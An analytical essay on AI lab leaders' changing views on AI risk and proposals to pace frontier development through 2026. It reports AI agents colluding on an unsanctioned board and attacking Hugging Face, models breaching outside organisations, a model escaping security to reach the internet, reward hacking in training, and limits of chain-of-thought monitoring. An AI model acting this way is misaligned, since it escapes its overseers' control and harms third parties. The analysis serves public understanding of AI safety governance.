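In November 2025, days after a new agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, Suleyman announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He meant very capable systems that work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, always serve people, and are not free to direct themselves. In December he said Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its makers' control.

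Suleyman had gone from treating superintelligence as a distraction to trying to build it, and he was talking more about control. Narrower systems are probably safer, because a program that only diagnoses illnesses has fewer ways to do harm. But customers often want an AI that can do many jobs without supervision. If a competitor sells one, Suleyman's limits will cost Microsoft money, and his promise to stop will hold only if the company keeps it despite the loss.

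### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did Prince Harry, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Concern about AI risk had lost ground in governments but was attracting people who disagreed on most other issues.

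Hinton signed this time, though he hadn't signed the pause letter in March 2023 and had said two months later that it was naive to expect anyone to stop.

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk, Suleyman and Zuckerberg didn't sign. The first three had signed the extinction statement of 2023, but this doesn't necessarily mean they had become less worried. The new statement called for a ban on much of what their companies were trying to do, while the earlier one had required nothing of them. A leader could think extinction quite likely and still refuse to sign because he expected China to ignore the ban or thought his own laboratory would be more careful than the others.

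Musk's absence is more revealing because he had signed the pause letter when xAI was still far behind. By October 2025 xAI had caught up, and a ban would have stopped it too. The difference suggests self-interest, though a six-month pause is also much easier to support than a ban with no fixed end.

### Less worry, different politics or a new emphasis

If the laboratory heads had become less worried, some of them should have given lower risk estimates or cited evidence that had reassured them. Amodei and Musk gave estimates at the top of their earlier ranges, Altman gave none, and nobody announced a method for controlling a superintelligence. Lovely allows that some leaders may really have changed their minds as AI developed, but warns that a chatbot that mostly follows instructions doesn't prove anyone could control something far smarter. He also quotes an anonymous employee at one of the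 companies, who had discussed extinction with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings" and found that the concern was usually genuine. This is one person's account from about late 2023, so it can't rule out a later change.

Politics explains Altman's testimony better. In his written statement he wrote a great deal about beating authoritarian countries and building data centres, which Cruz's committee wanted to hear about. But OpenAI had already opposed a binding safety law, California's Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024, under a Democratic president. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it and Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress and not from a single state, but Altman didn't ask Congress for them when he testified nine months later.

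So OpenAI's resistance to binding rules was probably not only a response to Trump. The company had more to lose from regulation in 2024 than in 2023, and Lovely thinks fear of regulation may have been the strongest new pressure on AI companies. Altman had clearly changed his position on how to address AI risk.

On the danger itself, Altman and Amodei most likely changed their emphasis rather than their beliefs. Amodei said he was doing this, and Altman's one-word answer of October 2025 suggests that he was too. But emphasis matters when the audience is deciding what to regulate. If Altman still believed in May 2025 that superhuman AI was the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he left that out of his written Senate testimony.

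## Why laboratory heads called for slowing down in 2026

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that a heavy-handed approval process for AI would be disastrous. By the end of November 2026 he was proposing limits on how intelligent AI should become, and Amodei had delayed the training of Anthropic's next model. They reached these positions in steps over the year, not all of them towards caution.

### A warning in January and a weaker pledge in February

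In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described the risks that his earlier essay on AI's benefits had left aside. He rejected "doomerism", by which he partly meant the belief that doom is inevitable, and called that belief false and self-fulfilling. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

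Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments. He wrote that these companies control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of people. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to write. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* reproduces another passage, in which Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own. He already thought recursive self-improvement might be close, but by his own later account he wasn't yet convinced that anyone needed to slow down.

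The next month, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate ones. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer's headline was "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic could argue that pausing alone achieves little if a less careful rival continues. But a company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new policy exempts Anthropic from pausing when the old pledge would have mattered most.

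### Amodei's case for binding rules

In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic had concentrated on transparency until then. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or even threaten humanity on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written at that point might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws, such as California's SB 53, that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It hoped lawmakers would learn from the disclosures what to regulate.

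He said Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, proved that the risks had arrived. He now wanted the government to regulate the most capable models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aeroplanes. Outside experts would test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. This proposal resembles the licences, safety tests and independent checks that Altman had asked the Senate for three years earlier.

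The opening of Amodei's essay weakens his defence of waiting. He compared Congress to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello. If Congress takes years to pass a law, a government that waits until the danger is clear will regulate it too late. Amodei conceded that the early measures were at least a year behind AI's progress. He also wrote that it had been hard to convince most policymakers of anything beyond a hands-off approach. That fits the friendly 2025 hearing, but it concerns what politicians would accept and doesn't show that earlier rules would have failed.

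Amodei sounded milder about jobs than in 2025, when he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. He wrote that he had given such warnings to help people prepare, not to be a "prophet of doom", and stressed that Anthropic helped customers find new work for their existing staff. But he still saw a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, so the change was mostly in tone.

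He also wrote that stricter measures might be necessary if AI systems became less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear materials, but that people shouldn't act prematurely. Within three months he proposed slowing AI development.

### From an option to a need

Anthropic raised the possibility of a slowdown on 4 June, in a blog post about AI that builds AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* treated this as a call to slow down, which goes further than wanting the option to do so. OpenAI published a report on 3 June arguing that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

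A week later ThePrint's *AI is now building itself, getting out of Human control* (2026) reported Amodei's view that every relevant developer in the world had to agree to slow down or pause. A company that promises to slow down on that condition doesn't have to do so until all its rivals agree.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included company leaders such as Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The next day, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to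 pace AI as models became more capable, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

Whether the laboratories really face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they want. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3 points, racing each other at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing while the other company slows is worth 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Only a penalty for racing would change that. But if the companies fear a catastrophe enough to value racing alone at only 2, a company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability $p$ should also slow down if

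$$3p>2p+(1-p),$$

which is true when $p$ is more than one half. In that case they mainly need a reason to trust each other, and outside inspectors could provide one. Their public statements fit the second case. A company that secretly preferred to win alone would have good reason to say the same things.

### The summer's incidents

The laboratory heads could cite the July attack on Hugging Face as a recent failure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

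Pachocki later wrote that the agents did avoid social engineering, which means tricking people into giving them access. So their training had taught them something about acceptable conduct, but not to leave other people's servers alone.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei later attributed the incidents partly to broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out. If a fault in a training task lets a model score well by cheating, training on that task rewards the cheating.

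None of the incidents killed anyone. They are evidence that the most safety-conscious companies could not reliably keep their own systems inside test environments, but only weak evidence that AI will destroy humanity.

### Pachocki's reasons for caution

Pachocki had succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make those standards mandatory.

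His worry about AI wasn't new. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results with reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague stayed at the office, wondering how to alert the public. He was recalling this three years later, but it is a plausible technical reason for his alarm. He said that what had changed in 2026 was OpenAI's ability to check what its models were doing.

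OpenAI's main method for this is chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its steps, and OpenAI rewards the model for its result without rewarding or punishing the steps themselves. The model then has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent, so researchers can read it for signs of a bad plan. Pachocki said OpenAI hid this reasoning from customers mostly to avoid pressure to clean it up.

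He gave three reasons why the method was becoming less reliable:

- Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise.
- They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- They can solve more problems without writing anything down.

The decline matters for Bostrom's argument about passing tests. In the earlier example, developers think there is a 50% chance that an AI is dangerous. If monitoring would catch 90% of dangerous AIs, a clean result lowers that probability to about 9%. If it would catch only 30%, a clean result lowers it to about 41%. A developer could therefore see the same clean result from two generations of models and have much less reason to trust the second.

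Pachocki thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was that people would need powerful AI to protect computer systems from hostile AI. But he didn't want this to become an excuse for recklessness.

Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was aiming its research at recursive self-improvement because that was the only way to stay at the frontier, but that a great acceleration was not the right choice for researchers as a whole. In the same week, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's AI agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. Pachocki was leading an effort that he hoped everyone would slow, which is consistent if he believed that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else, as Altman had reasoned in 2015.

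### Coxon's resignation

Two days after Pachocki's essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic and the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes his forecast that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up a stake in one of the world's most valuable companies is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

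Pachocki and Coxon agreed about much of the danger but drew opposite conclusions about their own jobs. Pachocki thought he could do more from inside a leading laboratory, while Coxon thought the laboratories were part of the danger. Amodei published his answer on 12 September, four days after the *Journal*'s story, and didn't mention Coxon.

### Why Amodei decided that time was worth buying

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI's capabilities. He meant that they should take enough time to make each model safe, and let outsiders confirm that it is, without halting training altogether.

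He said he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Using them to study alignment, he wrote, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, models were capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers could learn from.

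This matches Anthropic's statement in March 2023 that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level. But it is harder to reconcile with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper Amodei co-wrote, which argued that researchers could do useful safety work on the much weaker machines of the time. The 2023 pause letter had also suggested work for the six-month pause that didn't depend on capable models, such as agreeing on shared safety rules and setting up independent audits, both of which Amodei was now proposing.

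He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

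The second reason was new evidence about how AI systems behave. The forecast attached to it is more useful than a p(doom) because it has a deadline. By September 2027, security experts should be able to judge whether AI swarms have anything like the ability to do the damage the forecast describes. That will be harder if companies fix the faults first, since a swarm that behaves well may still have that ability.

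### How much AI was speeding up AI

Amodei's first reason is more difficult to assess, because the figures the companies publish measure work done by AI and say little about the speed of progress. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems. Suppose writing code takes up a fraction $f$ of the work of building a model, and AI does 80% of the coding in no time at all. If nothing else changes, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

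$$\frac{1}{1-0.8f}.$$

Progress becomes about 70% faster if coding is half the work, but only 19% faster if it is a fifth. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the code, or larger, because researchers might try experiments that used to take too long to program.

Pachocki's essay suggests another limit. He wrote that growing computing power is the main driver of progress, and that important improvements in algorithms tend to come with access to more of it. If so, a laboratory with thousands of AI systems doing research would still have to wait for its chips to finish their experiments. AI might also help design better chips, but factories take time to make them.

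Amodei could be right that progress accelerated in the summer, since he runs a laboratory and sees results that outsiders don't. But neither the share of code nor the days of work done by agents shows an acceleration, and a speedup seen over only a few months could be temporary. Even in November, he wrote that AI couldn't yet build its own successor without people.

A company has a reason to slow down before the evidence is conclusive if an acceleration in AI progress would leave little time to act once everyone could see it. How much the company should give up to slow down depends on how likely the acceleration is.

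### What an extra year or two would require

Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. He thought researchers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

That is a lot of time compared with his own warning. If a dangerous level of ability is $T$ months away at the present speed, and people want $G$ more months, progress has to fall to

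$$\frac{T}{T+G}$$

of its present speed. If the danger is a year away, gaining one more year means halving the speed. If it is six months away, gaining two years means cutting the speed by 80%. Amodei may have had a later and worse danger in mind than the botnet, which would make the necessary cut smaller. But he also wrote that progress would "still seem fast", and that would be hard to say of an 80% cut.

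He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

According to Infobae, the evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers at Anthropic. They could publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings. Infobae acknowledged that the measure was serious, but pointed out that it only let others watch what Anthropic did. The steps that would slow anyone down needed the agreement of competitors, an exemption from US antitrust law, or a treaty. Amodei compared a possible limit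 on AI self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, and thought such a limit was barely achievable.

The third step matters more to the plan than its place on the list suggests. Amodei estimated that American laboratories were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies slowed down enough to gain an extra year or two, they would lose their lead and perhaps fall behind, which he considers dangerous in itself. They could keep their lead only if China also agreed to slow down or if restrictions on chip exports slowed China down. By November Amodei was publicly backing three bills to tighten those restrictions.

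### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed to

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's proposal. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to accepting outside evaluators. Musk posted only that "Dario is right".

Altman's support therefore included the first step. Endorsing the general idea left harder questions open, such as how much to slow down, who would decide, and whether a company would hold back a model if a competitor did not. Later in September, xAI and Google joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia in signing a voluntary White House accord that called for internal controls and external auditors but set no limit on the pace of development.

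By then, Huang, Zuckerberg and Trump had rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei needed the agreement of the US and Chinese governments, which had opposite reasons for refusing it. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

At the United Nations Security Council that month, Altman went further than a general endorsement. He said developers shouldn't train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Taken literally, this is stricter than his 2023 proposal, which was mainly about testing a model before release. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2025 warning about prior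 approval, unless he wanted companies to judge the case for themselves.

The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises a post of 14 September in which he described two ways AI could go very badly. People could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become concentrated in a single person or company. He had named almost the same two dangers in February 2023. So his view of what might go wrong had changed less than his view of what governments and companies should do about it.

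In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman as saying that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security. Altman had told senators in 2023 that OpenAI would at times find something it didn't understand and need to pause. The company followed through despite the disruption to its work, but only after its own safeguards had failed.

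New products kept appearing despite the pauses. The Tribune cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Google, whose AI chief had also supported the call, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases don't prove that anyone was insincere, because a laboratory could release models it had already trained while slowing development of the next generation.

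### The dispute over handing control to AI

By November the laboratories were also arguing about whether people should stay in charge of even safe AI. On 4 November The Tribune reported a post in which Altman wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately constrain progress. He objected to a future in which people do whatever tasks an AI chooses to reward.

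Three weeks later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Lotz writes that Amodei disputed Axios' reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. According to a headline in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called the claims "absurd".

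Amodei's denial makes his own position clear, and a view that some employees hold isn't company policy. The report could still be accurate about the employees. Thousands of people work for Anthropic, and many of them are trying to build an AI with good values. Some may well conclude that if they succeed, the AI would make better decisions than people do.

They would have a serious argument. Most people already follow a doctor's advice without being able to check it, and a wise and benevolent AI might prevent wars or diseases that human governments would not. If people want control only to protect themselves against a badly designed AI, they need less control as they become more confident in the design.

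Altman gave a reason to keep control even then. He and Brockman said they strongly disagreed with a gradual handover, and Altman said, "I don't want to be a Labrador." A well-loved dog has food, safety and affection, but its owner makes every important choice. The baby in Hinton's comparison with a mother and her baby is in the same position, except that a baby grows up. On Altman's view, such a life would lack something valuable even if nothing went wrong.

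Another objection to the handover is practical. People can dismiss an incompetent doctor, but if they give an AI power that nobody can take back, a mistake about its values would be permanent. This objection doesn't rule out letting AI make many decisions that people can later overturn, which both companies plan to do. The difficult cases are in between, where people could legally overrule an AI but depend on it so much that they never do.

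### Two proposals on 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei published a second essay on pacing. Altman and Brockman published a shorter one a few hours later. All three asked for rules that would apply to every leading company, but Amodei proposed to limit different things than Altman and Brockman did.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit applies to | How soon a new model can help to build the next one | How far superintelligence exceeds people |
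| Measure | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| How the limit could change | A qualified agency could extend the wait | Limits could rise with confidence in safety and with human abilities |
| What the company had already done | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait | Paused training and evaluation in September and decided to publish its perplexity results |

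### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He objected to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. His September 2025 estimate of 25% can therefore be read as a risk he hopes to lower.

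Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Even if good safeguards are enough for present systems, they may not be enough for a superintelligence, and a company that believes they are will keep building one.

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to security, alignment and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. The company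 was also training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches objected in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check the delay. But it also found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a share prospectus on 26 October. Lying in a prospectus is legally risky, so the delay is probably real, though its exact length still depends on Anthropic's word.

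Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Six weeks is substantial compared with the lead Anthropic might lose to a competitor, but it adds little towards the extra year or two, since gaining one year would take almost nine such delays.

The waiting period could have a larger effect. Under Anthropic's experimental rule, a new model that advances the frontier can't help with research on more capable models for 14 days, though it can work on safety. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He compared the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

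The comparison works if each generation of AI builds the next one faster than the last. Suppose the first generation takes 120 days and every later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a waiting period, the time for any number of generations would stay below

$$120+60+30+\cdots=240\text{ days}.$$

With a 60-day wait after each model, ten generations would take about 840 days. With 90 days they would take about 1,140, and with Anthropic's 14 days about 380. The wait would limit the number of generations in a year, however fast the machines became, and give people time to examine each one.

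The wait doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be than the last. If companies can train only four models a year, they have a reason to make each step as large as possible, and a large step is harder to examine. Somebody also has to decide what counts as safety research, and for now Anthropic decides that for its own work. Pachocki wrote that progress on alignment had usually come mixed with progress on capabilities, so an exemption for safety work could allow much of the research that the rule is meant to delay.

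The waiting period was one of five principles Amodei wanted in a federal law. The others were risk assessments (including before a company trains a model or uses it internally), testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a government power to slow frontier AI development. The Business Times reports that the government could temporarily halt the development of a model too powerful to contain. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points.

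According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam answered that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. A regulator could favour the largest companies or a government's friends. Amodei had not ignored this danger, since in June he had asked for a narrower law to include protection against political favouritism. But the power to stop an entire technology would be far more tempting to abuse than the power to reject one unsafe release.

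### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman started from a different worry, that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. Slowing down would not solve this, because a slow developer would eventually reach the same level. They therefore proposed limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. A company would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the model.

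They suggested perplexity as the basis for these thresholds and called it their closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight options. The logarithm of perplexity is the same kind of loss that Amodei and his colleagues studied at OpenAI in 2020. The company was therefore proposing to regulate AI by the quantity whose steady fall had persuaded many of its founders to build bigger models.

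Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that a company can calculate without inventing a new test each year. It may also track the problem that worries Pachocki, since he found that better pretraining lets models solve more without writing down their reasoning. But models divide text into tokens differently, so companies would need a common unit and the same secret test text. Training a model to reason can also make it much more capable without improving its perplexity, and no level of perplexity obviously corresponds to being twice as smart as a person. Altman and Brockman acknowledged that other evaluations and some judgement would be necessary.

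Their idea of a limit had a precedent. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. That limit resembles Amodei's 2026 plan more than theirs, because it controls speed and sets no final ceiling. Altman admitted that a ceiling was "not a natural position for me to be excited about" but said he was excited about it anyway, writing, "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more."

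The same essay had also said in 2023 that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because it would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. Altman and Brockman now wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control, and that every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment. OpenAI could keep its own promise by stopping, but governments would need some of the surveillance its leaders had considered impractical three years before to enforce a limit on everyone else.

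## Do evidence, peers or incentives explain the changes?

By the end of November 2026, Altman and Amodei were both asking for limits that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. Readers who trust them will think the summer's incidents changed their minds, but both men also run leading companies, which a well-drafted limit might protect. Most earlier changes of position are just as hard to interpret, because the events that gave AI leaders new evidence often also brought them new friends, money or rivals.

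### Four explanations and what they predict

- **New evidence.** Views should move soon after a capability result or an incident, and people who see the same result should move in the same direction. Timelines and risk estimates should change first.
- **Peers.** Views should move after contact with people who are already persuaded, even if no new result has come out.
- **Incentives.** Public positions should follow funding, competition and politics. They should change mostly in convenient directions, and what leaders ask for should change more than their estimates of the danger.
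- **Selection.** Individuals should hardly change at all. Worried people founded the laboratories, so worried people run them.

Selection can have a large effect even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a share $w$ of able researchers are very worried about AGI, and they are $k$ times as likely as the others to found a company devoted to it, because people who are alarmed by AGI also think it is possible. The share of founders who are worried is then

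$$\frac{kw}{kw+(1-w)}.$$

If 10% of researchers are worried about AI risk, and worried researchers are 20 times as likely as others to found an AGI company, about 69% of the founders will be worried. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fit this pattern, since at least some founders of each were worried before they started it. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Pichai run companies that grew large by selling other things, so they weren't selected for their views on AGI, and they have sounded much calmer.

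Selection also happens when people leave. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) discusses Coxon's resignation using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving an institution you think is going wrong, and "voice", staying to try to change it. If the most worried people keep leaving a laboratory, the remaining staff will sound less worried as a group, even if none of them has changed their mind.

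### Testing the explanations on four leaders

| Who and when | What changed | What came before | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2012 | Began to see AI as a threat to his plans for Mars | Lunch with Hassabis | Peers |
| Amodei, 2014 to 2016 | Moved into AI, then into safety research | Rapid progress in AI; friends who took the risk seriously | Evidence and peers |
| Altman, early 2015 | Called for regulation of superhuman AI | Bostrom's book; advice from Amodei, Muehlhauser and others | Peers |
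| Hinton, early 2023 | Decided that digital minds could be better than brains | ChatGPT; his own work on analog chips | Evidence |
| Musk, March to July 2023 | Signed the pause letter and launched xAI | OpenAI's success without him | Incentives |
| Altman, May 2025 | Went from proposing licences to warning against prior approval | A bigger business and a new government | Incentives |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Went from seeing little point in a slowdown to calling for one | Faster progress; the attack on Hugging Face | Evidence |
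| Altman, September to November 2026 | Called for limits on training and on how intelligent AI becomes | Escapes by OpenAI's own agents; public alarm | Evidence, with some public pressure |

Labels are easy to fit after the fact, so the overall pattern matters more than any single row. Peer influence fits best in the early cases, when a book or a conversation could be the first serious argument someone had heard. Incentives fit best for Musk and Altman, who changed what they did or asked for, but neither said the danger had become smaller. Evidence fits best after 2022, when there were far more capable systems to react to.

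The date when a leader's view changed isn't enough to show why it changed. ChatGPT showed researchers what language models could do, but it also created a huge market, got reporters interested in the risk of human extinction, and pushed every other laboratory to catch up with OpenAI. A leader who changed position in 2023 could have been responding to any of these.

Paul Christiano is a better test because he had worked among worried people for years. In 2014 he thought it unlikely that one AI project could outcompete the rest of the world. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Peer influence doesn't easily explain the change, since he had long known people more alarmed than he was. But he spoke in the week of Coxon's resignation,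 which may have made it easier to say such things in public.

Peers can change what people say without changing what they believe. On the page for its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the short statement aimed to overcome this. If it worked, some signatories had long been worried and only needed to see that others would sign too, though to outsiders they would seem to have suddenly changed their minds.

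An employer can also keep someone quiet. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he tweeted that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His job may have delayed his warning, but it doesn't explain why he came to think AI was dangerous.

GPT-4 alarmed Bengio but not Gates. Evidence alone can't explain this difference, because if only results drove opinion, GPT-4 should have affected both men in much the same way. How people interpret a result depends a lot on what they already believe.

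### The case that fear serves the companies

Many critics think incentives explain far more than the table suggests. They accuse the laboratories of regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to protect the companies already in it.

If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, a company with revenue of $20 billion would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would lose half. The large company might welcome the law even if it didn't improve safety. Rules against releasing powerful models openly would help the company even more, since it would no longer have to compete with models that anyone can download for free.

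Andrew Ng made this charge in October 2023. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that two bad ideas were coming together: that AI could make people extinct, and that burdensome licensing would make AI safer. The same month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture AI regulation. He thought the real catastrophe would be a few companies controlling the technology. Both critics were attacking a real proposal, since Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency five months earlier.

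Two years later, the charge came from the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was deeply afraid of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. California had passed one of those laws, SB 53, a few weeks earlier with Anthropic's support.

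Amodei answered within days. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because so many of them were its customers. The exemption is a good answer on that law, since a company that wanted to crush small competitors would be unlikely to support exempting them. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic earns money from start-ups that build products on Claude but could benefit from having fewer start-ups that train competing models.

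Sacks had his own interests, as an investor and as an official whose government wanted fewer rules. Those interests are a reason to check his claim, but they don't make it false.

Anthropic's planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, gave critics another motive to point to. One reaction Alberto describes to Amodei's September 2026 essay was that it was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". A warning that a product may be too powerful to control implies that it is powerful. A slowdown agreed by everyone could also keep the leading companies ahead, and Alberto thinks others will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. China's *Global Times* made a similar charge about international competition, writing of "regulatory monopolies".

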